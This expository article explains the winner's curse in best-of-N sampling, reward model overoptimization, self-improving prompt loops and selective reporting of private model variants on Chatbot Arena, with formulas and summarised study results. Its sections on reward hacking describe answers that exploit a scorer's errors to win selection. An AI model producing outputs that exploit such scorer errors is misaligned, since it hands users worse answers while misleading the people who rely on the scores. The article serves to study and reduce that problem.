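A language model chooses each word partly at random, so it can give many different answers to the same question. Best-of-N sampling generates N complete answers, rates each one with a learned scorer and returns the one with the highest score. It therefore selects only once, unlike step-by-step search, which selects at every stage of an answer. Each score is only an estimate of the answer's quality, so the winning score tends to be higher than the answer's true quality. With some scorers, raising N beyond a certain point also makes the winning answers themselves worse.

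The scorer is commonly either a verifier or a reward model. A verifier learns from answers marked right or wrong and estimates the chance that a new answer is right. A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. In the standard method, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, each answer has a score r, and a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))). This probability is 73 percent if A's score is 1 higher than B's, and 88 percent if it is 2 higher. Training fits the scores that make the observed choices most likely. Only differences between scores matter, since adding 10 to every score changes none of the probabilities. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and in what follows the average answer has a score of 0.

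### Half quality, half error

Suppose an answer's score is its quality plus an independent error, both normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 16 standard normal draws averages 1.77, so the highest-scoring of 16 answers has an expected score of 1.77 × √2 = 2.50. Half of the variance in scores comes from quality, so an answer's expected quality is half its score, by the same shrinkage formula as for a company's projects. The winner's expected quality is therefore 1.25, and the other 1.25 of its expected score is error.

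| N | Winner's score | Winner's quality | Quality of the best answer drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

As N grows, the gap between score and quality keeps widening, but expected quality never falls, because the highest score tends to rise with N and expected quality rises with the score. A widening gap is therefore not evidence that the answers are getting worse. More generally, a higher score never lowers expected quality if the errors are independent of quality and the logarithm of their density is concave, as it is for normal and uniform errors. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives an equivalent formula for choosing among whole models.

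### The first measured declines

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, found that giving a real verifier more solutions to choose from can lower accuracy. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters on school arithmetic problems and had it write 100 solutions to each training problem. They marked each solution by its final answer alone and trained a verifier on the results. When the verifier picked from 100 solutions per test problem, the 6-billion-parameter model did slightly better than a fine-tuned model with 175 billion parameters and no verifier. Accuracy rose until the verifier had about 400 solutions to choose from, then started to fall. They suspected that a wider search turns up more wrong solutions that fool the verifier.

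It takes a lot of human judgements to measure such a decline precisely. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost by letting a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, stand in for people. They used its preferences between pairs of answers to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then picked answers with a small model and rated the winners with the gold model. The gold score first rose with N and then fell, following the curve

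R = d(α − βd).

Here R is the gain over an average answer, and d measures how far selection has shifted the distribution of answers. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted their results up to 60,000.

The quantity d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To calculate this divergence, we take each possible winning answer, ask how many times likelier it is as a winner than as an ordinary draw, and average the logarithm of that ratio over the winners. Let u be the share of ordinary answers that score below a given answer. For an ordinary draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the winner of N draws, it has density Nu^(N−1), and the average of ln u is −1/N. The divergence is therefore

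ln N + (N − 1)·(−1/N) = ln N − (N − 1)/N,

which is 1.8 for N = 16, 5.9 for N = 1,000 and 10.0 for N = 60,000. If a scorer's curve peaks at d = 2, the best N is about 150, and the gain is gone only at about 24 million.

This derivation assumes that no two answers are the same. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, prove that in general the formula is only an upper bound. If a model gives each of two possible answers half the time, the true divergence can't exceed ln 2, about 0.69, because even a perfect choice only doubles the probability of the better answer. The formula is nearly exact if N² times the probability of the most likely answer is well below 1, which is realistic for long answers and moderate N.

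In the normal model, quality grows roughly in proportion to d, so β would be about zero. Gao and colleagues think the β in their results comes mainly from answers unlike the scorer's training examples. For instance, if longer answers were always better in training, the scorer may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

### Rare, extreme errors

Even a rare scoring error can ruin best-of-N if N is large. Suppose that answer quality follows a standard normal distribution and that a scorer measures it perfectly, except that one answer in a thousand gets an enormous score whatever its quality. The scorer picks the best of the N answers if none is affected, but otherwise it picks an affected answer, which is on average no better than a random one. The winner's expected quality is therefore 0.999^N times the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. This is 1.52 for N = 10,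 2.27 for N = 100, 1.19 for N = 1,000 and practically zero for N = 10,000.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential. Let V be an answer's quality, with density f, and let X be an independent error. Suppose we accept only answers that score at least t. Their expected quality is

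E[V | X + V ≥ t] = ∫ v·f(v)·P(X ≥ t − v) dv / ∫ f(v)·P(X ≥ t − v) dv.

Each quality v is weighted by the chance that the error is at least t − v. For example, if a heavy-tailed error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, an answer with quality 2 needs an error of 8 to reach a score of 10, which is about twice as likely as the error of 10 that an average answer needs. To reach a score of 100, they need errors of 98 and 100, and the error of 98 is only 6 percent more likely. As t grows, the weights become equal, and the expected quality falls back to that of an average answer. The proof also requires the tail of quality to be sufficiently thinner than the tail of the error.

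With standard normal errors, an error of at least 8 is about 80 million times as likely as one of at least 10, so high scores increasingly favour good answers. Kwa and colleagues prove that expected quality grows without limit as t rises if the error's tail falls faster than every exponential and quality has no upper limit. Exponential errors are an intermediate case. If quality is standard normal and the chance of an error above x is e^(−x), the weights settle at e^v and expected quality levels off at 1. Best-of-N has much the same effect as a threshold, because the highest of many scores almost certainly exceeds any given t.

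Kwa and colleagues also looked at the scores from two open reward models. On 16,000 answers written by a Llama model, the scores of the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, looked approximately normal. They then used an optimizer to search for text with extreme scores, but the highest score it found was 2.24, too low to suggest a heavy tail. These results are some evidence that the scorer's errors are light-tailed too, but not proof. The theorems on thresholds also assume that the errors are independent of quality, which is unlikely.

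### Wrong answers with a longer upper tail

Independent heavy-tailed errors bring the winner's quality back down to average, but no lower. The winner becomes worse than an ordinary answer only if high errors occur mainly among poor answers. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse this for questions with a definite right answer. If a share p of the model's answers is correct, N draws contain about Np correct answers and N(1 − p) wrong ones. Best-of-N succeeds when the highest-scoring correct answer scores above the highest-scoring wrong one.

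Going from one answer to two helps if a correct answer usually outscores a wrong one. Let w be the probability that it does. Two draws give two correct answers with probability p² and one of each kind with probability 2p(1 − p), so the success rate changes by

p² + 2p(1 − p)w − p = p(1 − p)(2w − 1),

which is positive when w is above one half. For normal scores, this means that correct answers have the higher mean.

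For large N, the spread matters more than the mean. The highest of m normal scores with mean μ and standard deviation σ is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln m). The second term grows without limit, so the group with the larger σ eventually has the highest score. Together, the two conditions give four phases:

| Phase | From N = 1 to N = 2 | Success rate for very large N | Scores of correct answers, if normal |
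|---|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | Rises | Approaches 100% | Higher mean, equal or larger spread |
| Delayed improvement | Falls | Approaches 100% | Lower mean, larger spread |
| Reward hacking | Rises | Approaches 0% | Higher mean, smaller spread |
| Steady decline | Falls | Approaches 0% | Lower mean, equal or smaller spread |

As an example of reward hacking, suppose half of the answers are correct. Scores for correct answers have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and scores for wrong answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5.

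| N | Average highest score, correct | Average highest score, wrong | Chance that the winner is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | 50% |
| 20 | 3.04 | 2.31 | 76% |
| 200 | 4.01 | 3.76 | 65% |
| 2,000 | 4.74 | 4.86 | 44% |
| 20,000 | 5.35 | 5.78 | 21% |

Yano and colleagues estimate where the wrong answers catch up by setting the two approximate maxima equal, which gives

n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)² ),

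where c stands for correct and w for wrong. In this example n* is 90, although the average highest scores really cross near 900, because √(2 ln m) overstates the expected maximum. Accuracy peaks before either point. The formula is thus a rough warning of decline, and Yano and colleagues themselves say it does not give the exact best N.

The theory also shows that, even when correct answers have the longer tail, failures fall much more slowly with an imperfect scorer than with a perfect checker. With a perfect checker, the failure rate is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially. With normally distributed scores, it falls only roughly as a power of N. If the standard deviation for correct answers is 1.2 times that for wrong ones, the failure rate falls roughly as N^−0.44, so ten times as many answers cut failures to a little over a third, ignoring factors that change more slowly.

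To test the theory, Yano and colleagues used 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model, with 10,000 answers for each, and scored the answers with six reward models. Correct answers had the higher mean score in 89 percent of cases. In 71 percent, they also had the smaller spread, which is the condition for reward hacking. Yet for each of the four reward models with full results in the appendix, average accuracy kept rising from N = 32 to N = 8,192. On these problems, the predicted decline often starts only when N is too large to be practical, or the normal model exaggerates it. On the school arithmetic problems, the scores of wrong answers were skewed towards low values under all six reward models, so part of their extra spread is in the lower tail, which doesn't affect the highest score.

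### What more training data adds

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with newer models. They trained scorers with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, using a reward model with 70 billion parameters to supply the preferences. They then used the scorers to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. At the best N for each scorer, the gain grew linearly with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. Raising M from 600 to 300,000 increases √(ln M) by only 40 percent.

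Their explanation is again a maximum of normal draws. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and in their model they carry no information about any others. If a share p of these answers is relevant to a new prompt, a scorer can at best identify the best of about 2pM answers. With σ as the standard deviation of quality and K as the KL divergence from ordinary answers, the gain is at most

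σ√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Once K reaches about ln(pM), more selection can't raise this limit. K is close to ln N − 1 for large N, so a developer with more comparisons can use a larger N.

Real scorers learn about answers they have never seen. The model accounts for this only through p, but it still fits very well. For the smallest scorer, √(ln M) explains 99.2 percent of the variation in peak gain, compared with 57 percent for M itself. But ln M explains 99.0 percent, so the data support slow growth more firmly than they support the exact formula. The fit was only slightly worse when Aouad and colleagues added realistic noise that reversed a third of the preferences.

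### Stopping early and selecting less sharply

If quality peaks at some N, the simplest remedy is to stop there. Finding the peak normally requires answers that have been checked for correctness, but Yano and colleagues propose a rule that uses only the scores. After at least 32 answers, the rule fits two normal curves to the scores and assumes that the curve with the higher mean represents the correct answers. Sampling stops if the other curve is wider and N has passed the estimated n*.

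With a limit of 8,192 answers, the stopping rule reduced sampling by 21 to 32 percent across the four scorers. Overall accuracy changed by between −0.1 and +0.7 percentage points. On problems where accuracy had been falling, the success rate with one scorer rose from 5.7 to 11.6 percent, so stopping early recovered only part of the loss. With smaller limits, the rule sometimes stopped when more answers would have helped, which lowered overall accuracy by up to about 0.4 points.

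Choosing the final answer by a vote among the top-ranked solutions reduces the influence of any one extreme score. Cobbe and colleagues found that this worked best with the top three to five of 100 solutions, and with about the top 30 of 3,200.

Regularized selection keeps the distribution of chosen answers close to that of ordinary ones. One version picks an answer with probability proportional to e^(b × score), where a smaller b favors high scores less strongly. In the normal model, with the same KL divergence as best-of-16 and a very large pool of answers, the chosen answer has an expected score of 2.71 and an expected quality of 1.35, so half of the expected score is still error. Aouad and colleagues found that the peak gain from this method followed the same √(ln M) curve as best-of-N.

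A limit on the KL divergence also can't guarantee protection against heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that some distributions of answers have an arbitrarily high average score with almost no divergence. They do this by raising the chance of an error above t to c/t, which adds at least about c to the average. If errors originally exceed t with probability 1/t³, the divergence is about (c/t)·ln(ct²), which approaches zero as t grows. With c = 1 and t = 10,000, it is less than 0.002. A cap on the score prevents this because it limits how large any single error can be.

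Another option is to average several scorers. If each error has variance 1 and every pair has correlation ρ, the average of k scorers has an error variance of ρ + (1 − ρ)/k. With 16 answers, going from one scorer to five raises the winner's expected quality from 1.25 to 1.61 if the errors are independent, but only to 1.40 if ρ is 0.5. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of scorers would raise it only to 1.44. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues, who report that such ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

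### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

A scorer's errors tend to be largest on answers unlike its training examples. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) therefore subtract a penalty for unfamiliarity from each score, the opposite of the bonus that UCB algorithms give to rarely tried arms. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. The network's error is small for familiar answers and large for unusual ones, so they use it as the penalty.

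The test used a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and a penalty trained only on school arithmetic (GSM8K). The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best N and at N = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K, best N | GSM8K, N = 512 | MATH-500, best N | MATH-500, N = 512 | BIG-Bench Hard, best N | BIG-Bench Hard, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
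| Score minus penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, choosing the best N for the plain score recovers nearly 8 of the points lost at N = 512. Adding the penalty recovers almost 10 without tuning N, and tuning N as well adds another 1.5. Yu and colleagues say that accuracy with the penalty improves steadily with N, but their figures show this final drop of 1.5 points. They also say that a selection rule by Huang and colleagues, which limits a different measure of distance, the χ² divergence, improves steadily with N but seldom beats plain best-of-N at its best N.

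On the two harder tests, the best method was to pick the most typical answer without using the reward model's score. The scorer did more harm than good on those questions, and the penalty partly offset that harm. Some of the penalty's benefit may also come from ranking badly formatted answers lower. In one of the paper's examples, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was wrong and in the wrong format, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. A penalty for unfamiliarity can also reject a correct answer because it is unusual.

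### Scoring the winner again

Scoring the winner a second time and using only the new score reduces the overestimate to the extent that the scorer's error changes between scorings. A language model that writes out its reasoning before giving a grade may give the same answer a 7 one time and an 8 the next. A standard reward model returns the same number every time, so a second score from it adds no information.

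In the normal model with 16 answers, the winner's first score averages 2.50, of which 1.25 is quality and 1.25 is error. If the errors in the first and second scores have correlation ρ, the second score averages 1.25 + 1.25ρ. With ρ = 0, the second score equals the winner's quality on average. If half of the error variance is random and half is persistent, ρ is 0.5 and the second score averages 1.88. The drop from 2.50 is then only half of the overestimate, though it could be mistaken for all of it. Averaging many scores for each answer before choosing removes the random half of the error variance and raises the winner's expected quality to 1.44. The persistent half remains, so the winner's score is still 0.72 too high on average.

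Persistent error acts like a separate bias for each answer. As Arbuzov points out, when options have different biases, selection favours those whose biases raise their estimates the most. A new scorer trained on fresh data may have the same biases if its labels are of the same kind, just as Bastani and colleagues found that a second straight line repeated the first one's error at the highest dose.

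The check therefore has to come from a source whose errors are unrelated to the scorer's. A program can be checked with a set of tests, and an arithmetic problem against the known answer. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) applies the same principle to decision rules by evaluating them on real outcomes that the optimizer did not use. People can judge open-ended answers, but their judgments are not fully independent of a scorer trained on human preferences. Gao and colleagues warn that people sometimes prefer an answer that only appears to do what they want, and a reward model can learn the same mistake.

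Such a check needs only one judgement per prompt, because only the highest-scoring response is judged. With 400 prompts and right-or-wrong answers, the standard error of the measured accuracy is at most 2.5 percentage points. A developer who uses those prompts to pick the best N needs another set to measure accuracy at that N, because the highest of several measured accuracies tends to be too high.

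## Choosing model versions by test score: self-improvement loops and leaderboards

Best-of-N sampling picks an answer to each prompt independently. But a developer who compares versions of a system by test score usually builds the next version on the winner, so a lucky score in one round can affect every later round. The overestimate can then accumulate, especially if the developer reuses the same test questions.

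### A loop that keeps what scores better

Litao Hu and Yutong Tang studied such a loop in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, an October 2026 paper. A language model is given its current instruction and four questions it got wrong, then writes four new instructions. The loop scores these on a fixed set of questions, the selection set. Under a rule called greedy acceptance, it adopts the highest-scoring one if it scores higher than the current instruction. Hu and Tang measured true accuracy on 600 questions held out from the selection.

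The theory assumes that the true effects of new instructions are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation s. Each measured gain contains two errors. The first is the same for all candidates in a round, because the loop compares them with the same current instruction on the same questions. The second is separate for each candidate and has standard deviation σ. The shared error doesn't affect which candidate wins, and it averages zero on fresh questions.

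The average overstatement is the same as for any options whose true values and errors are both normal. With g as the expected maximum of K standard normal draws, the best candidate's gain is too high by

g·σ²/√(s² + σ²).

Suppose there are four candidates and s is 7 percentage points. With 16 questions, σ might be 5.6 points, which would make the overstatement 3.6 points. With 256 questions, σ falls to 1.4 points and the overstatement falls to 0.3.

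### Adopting a harmful change

The formula applies to the highest-scoring candidate whether or not the loop adopts it. Among adopted changes, the overstatement can be much larger. In the simplest case, there is one candidate, which lowers accuracy by e, and the noise in its measured gain is normally distributed with standard deviation e. The loop adopts the candidate only if the noise exceeds e, which happens 16 percent of the time. When it does, the noise averages φ(1)/(1 − Φ(1)) = 1.53 times e, so the change appears on average to raise accuracy by 0.53e when it actually lowers it by e.

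| True effect | Chance of adoption | Average measured gain if adopted | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| +e | 84% | 1.29e | 0.29e |
| 0 | 50% | 0.80e | 0.80e |
| −e | 16% | 0.53e | 1.53e |
| −2e | 2% | 0.37e | 2.37e |

The measured gain is unbiased across all attempted changes. The bias comes entirely from counting only the adopted changes, and it is largest for the most harmful changes.

Harmful changes were common in the experiments. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4 to 39 percent of rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and task. If every candidate change is harmful and each round uses fresh questions, accuracy falls with each change adopted, even though each one had a measured gain.

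Someone who knows μ and s can set a better threshold. If the errors are independent with standard deviation e, the posterior mean of a change is positive only when its measured gain exceeds −μe²/s². With μ = −7, s = 7 and e = 7.9 points, a plausible error for 16 questions, the threshold is 8.9 points. Each question is worth 6.25 points, so a new instruction has to get at least two more questions right. With 256 questions, the threshold falls to 0.6 points.

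### How a lucky score becomes a bar

Most loops reuse the selection set in every round. Suppose the current instruction would average 10 correct answers on fresh sets of 16 questions, but got 12 right on the selection set by luck. A new instruction that averages 11 is better, but if it scores 11 on the selection set, the loop rejects it. The current instruction keeps its two lucky answers in every later round because the questions don't change.

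Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism lock-in. Lock-in can happen only if later candidates don't share the luck, and rewrites of one instruction may well share some of it. Their results are consistent with lock-in but don't prove it. When the loop replaced an instruction it had already selected on the same 16 questions, the new gain was overstated by 5.2 points on average, compared with a theoretical 9.7 for fresh questions. The total overstatement relative to the starting instruction still grew, from an average of 7.6 points in the first three rounds to 13.6 in rounds 11 to 20.

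It is unclear whether the bar blocks many real improvements. In the late rounds of runs that measured every candidate, 16 percent of candidates did better on the held-out questions, while 1.7 percent did better on the selection set. But only 2.3 percent improved held-out accuracy by more than 1.8 points, about one standard error, so most of the apparent missed improvements could be noise.

The bar may also keep out harmful changes. In one small trial, drawing new questions every round raised the number of adoptions from 16 to 33 over three runs, but lowered the average true gain from 21.3 to 14.4 points. New questions remove the carried-over luck, but they also give each harmful change another chance to score well by chance.

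### What the loops gained

Hu and Tang fixed the hypotheses for their main study before the first run. They used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on three tasks: TREC (sorting questions by the type of answer they need), Banking77 (sorting customers' messages to a bank) and GSM8K. The table gives averages over eight greedy runs, in percentage points. The excess is the final selection score minus held-out accuracy.

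| Model and task | True gain, 16 questions | Excess | True gain, 256 questions | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

On Banking77, the selection score on 16 questions rose by 12.5 points, although true accuracy did not improve. A larger selection set clearly led to better instructions only on TREC, and it required 16 times as many evaluations.

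The same problem affected GEPA, a widely used program that improves instructions by having a model reflect on its mistakes. With 16 validation questions, its validation score rose by 38.8 points on TREC and 18.8 on Banking77, while true accuracy rose by 19.2 and 1.2. When GEPA started from an instruction it had already optimized, the score rose by 25 points on both tasks, while true accuracy rose by 1.6 and 4.1. GEPA's published results come from separate test sets, so these figures don't cast doubt on them. Using 256 questions made the validation scores far more accurate but did not detectably improve the instructions, perhaps because the smaller set allowed much more search with the same number of evaluations.

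### Stricter thresholds

Hu and Tang also tested stricter acceptance rules. In single decisions, each based on 16 fresh questions, greedy acceptance lowered accuracy by an average of 0.47 points. A Bayesian rule, with a prior from earlier runs, avoided this loss mainly because it adopted changes less often, in 8 percent of decisions instead of 44 percent. More than half of the changes it adopted were still harmful.

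No rule reliably beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. With 16 questions, the Bayesian rule ended an average of 2.1 points below greedy (standard error 1.1), and choosing on half of the questions and confirming on the other half ended 1.6 points below (standard error 1.2). A conventional significance test did much worse on TREC, ending 7.4 points below greedy for the smaller model and 12.3 for the larger. A new instruction passes at the 5 percent level only if it gains at least five of the 16 questions, and more if it loses any, but a true improvement of 10 points produces an average net gain of fewer than two. The test's 5 percent limit on false positives also no longer holds when the loop first picks the best of four candidates and reuses the questions. Stricter rules didn't help, possibly because the current instruction's lucky score already acts as a threshold.

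### Correcting the reported gain

A developer can leave the loop unchanged and correct only the figure it reports. Hu and Tang compared the uncorrected figure with two alternatives. The first shrinks each adopted candidate's lead over the other candidates, based on the noise observed in the loop. The second is an audit, which scores the starting and current instructions on 64 questions not used for selection. Each cell gives the average error, then the typical (root-mean-square) error, in points.

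| Estimate of the gain | 16 selection questions | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop's own report | +10.8, 15.5 | +6.1, 9.0 | +1.8, 4.7 |
| Shrinkage | +0.7, 10.7 | −0.7, 7.6 | −1.4, 5.3 |
| Audit with 64 questions | 0.0, 5.7 | −0.1, 6.3 | 0.0, 6.7 |

The audit takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of what a loop with 16 questions uses to score its candidates. With 256 selection questions, the score the loop reports has a smaller typical error than the audit's score, because little bias remains and the audit uses fewer questions. Shrinkage needs no extra questions, but it can't remove the luck that all the candidates share. With 16 questions and greedy acceptance, the average error after shrinkage ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points across settings.

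Rerunning the same test removes only the random part of the error, as with a learned scorer. When Hu and Tang scored the final GSM8K instructions three times on the 600 held-out questions, each score varied by only about 0.7 points.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, instead propose repeated splits to estimate how well a tuning procedure performs, not just the one version it produced. After the search ends, they freeze a shortlist of versions and split a separate pool of questions many times. As in nested cross-validation, they use one part of each split to weight the versions and the other to measure them, then average the results.

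Zhang and colleagues' proof requires weights that change smoothly with the scores, so it doesn't cover picking the top scorer. In their main experiments, each version's weight is proportional to e^score, with scores between 0 and 1. Two versions with accuracies of 80 and 60 percent would get weights of about 0.55 and 0.45, for a weighted average of 71 percent, but a developer who deploys the better version would get 80 percent. They acknowledge that the quantity they estimate can differ from the performance of the version the tuner returns.

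### Private variants on a public leaderboard

Developers also choose among versions of a model before releasing it to the public. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, see two anonymous answers to their prompt and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into scores with the same formula that reward models use for preferences. A 100-point lead means winning 64 percent of votes.

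In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues examined data from 2 million of these comparisons and 243 public models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard. Providers could test many variants and publish only the best. To find unreleased models, the researchers collected 5,864 comparisons between January and March 2025 and asked the models who had made them. They identified 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and 10 from Google. According to the conference version of the paper, Meta then made one model public, which ranked second.

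They also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly points out that the margins of error overlap, but a provider allowed to publish only the higher score still benefits from the difference. If the margins of about 21 points are 95 percent intervals, the higher of two such scores is about 6 points too high on average.

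### How much of the lead is luck

Singh and colleagues and LMArena gave very different estimates of how much testing many variants raises the best score. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 variants raised it by about 50 points, although a summary in the same paper still gives 100 points for 10 variants. LMArena estimated an increase of about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each.

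Singh and colleagues and the leaderboard's operators disagree mostly about what to count as bias. After 3,000 votes, the noise in a score has a standard deviation of 6.34 points. For 50 identical variants, Singh and colleagues use the approximation √(2 ln n) to calculate that the highest score is 17.7 points too high. The exact expected maximum gives 14.3, which is closer to the operators' figure. If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, Singh and colleagues put the bias at about 56 points. The exact calculation puts the best-scoring variant 47 points above the average, but 91 percent of the variance in scores comes from real differences, so about 43 of those points are real and only 4 are overestimate.

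The operators make the same objection in *Feedback on Figure 7*, where they argue that helping providers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. They are right that most of the 50 points is not an error in the score. But a provider that tests 27 variants will still tend to rank above an equally capable one that tests only one, and its chosen model may be better mainly at winning Arena votes. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on more Arena data, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, while its accuracy on a general knowledge test hardly changed. LMArena replies that ArenaHard, which uses a language model as judge, doesn't represent the real leaderboard, and that any provider may test as many variants as capacity allows.

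### Fresh votes and disclosure

Votes cast after a model's release had no influence on its selection, so including them reduces the overestimate. In its reply, LMArena promised to mark a score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes if the provider had tested more than 10 variants in parallel. If the 3,000 earlier votes still count, 60 percent of the overestimate remains at that point, or about 8.6 points for the best of 50 identical variants. Using only the fresh votes would remove the overestimate but make the score noisier.

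By April 2026, the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* covered every released model that had been tested anonymously. Such a model's score stays preliminary until it has "enough" fresh votes, a number the policy doesn't specify. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models, which meets another of Singh and colleagues' requests. They had also asked for a limit on private variants, such as three at a time, and for every score to be published. Under a more recent version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena still sets no fixed limit on private variants and shares private results only with the provider.

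If the number of variants were disclosed, readers could calculate the maximum expected overestimate. For 27 variants with 3,000 votes each, it is about 13 points, which applies only if all the variants are equally good. Publishing all 27 scores would be much more useful, because readers could then estimate how much of the variance is noise. If the scores had a standard deviation of 21 points, noise would account for about 9 percent of the variance, and readers would need to shrink the winner's lead over the average by that share. If the standard deviation were 7 points, they would need to shrink the lead by about 82 percent.

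Researchers who tune a model's settings can report its expected validation performance, which is the highest validation score they would get, on average, from n trials. This shows how much a result depends on the amount of tuning. It still includes the luck in the highest score, so it doesn't replace testing the chosen version on new data.

In 2019, Jesse Dodge and colleagues proposed the first estimator of the expected highest score among n trials. It averages the highest score over all possible draws of n results from the B trials run, allowing repeats within a draw. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that allowing repeats makes the estimate too low on average. If two trials score 70 and 80, the four possible ordered pairs have maxima of 70, 80, 80 and 80, which average 77.5. Their unbiased alternative uses each trial at most once per draw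 and gives 80. They also found that bootstrap intervals meant to contain the true value 95 percent of the time did so only about 70 percent of the time for n = 20, even with 50 trials.

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, compared two text classifiers using 15 to 30 trials of each, drawn from 100 real ones. The unbiased estimator of the expected best score picked the wrong classifier more often than the original, biased one. When it estimates the best score for the same number of trials as were run, the unbiased estimator is the highest score observed, so it depends entirely on one trial. The original estimator also had the smaller mean squared error in their simulations, and they recommend it despite its bias.
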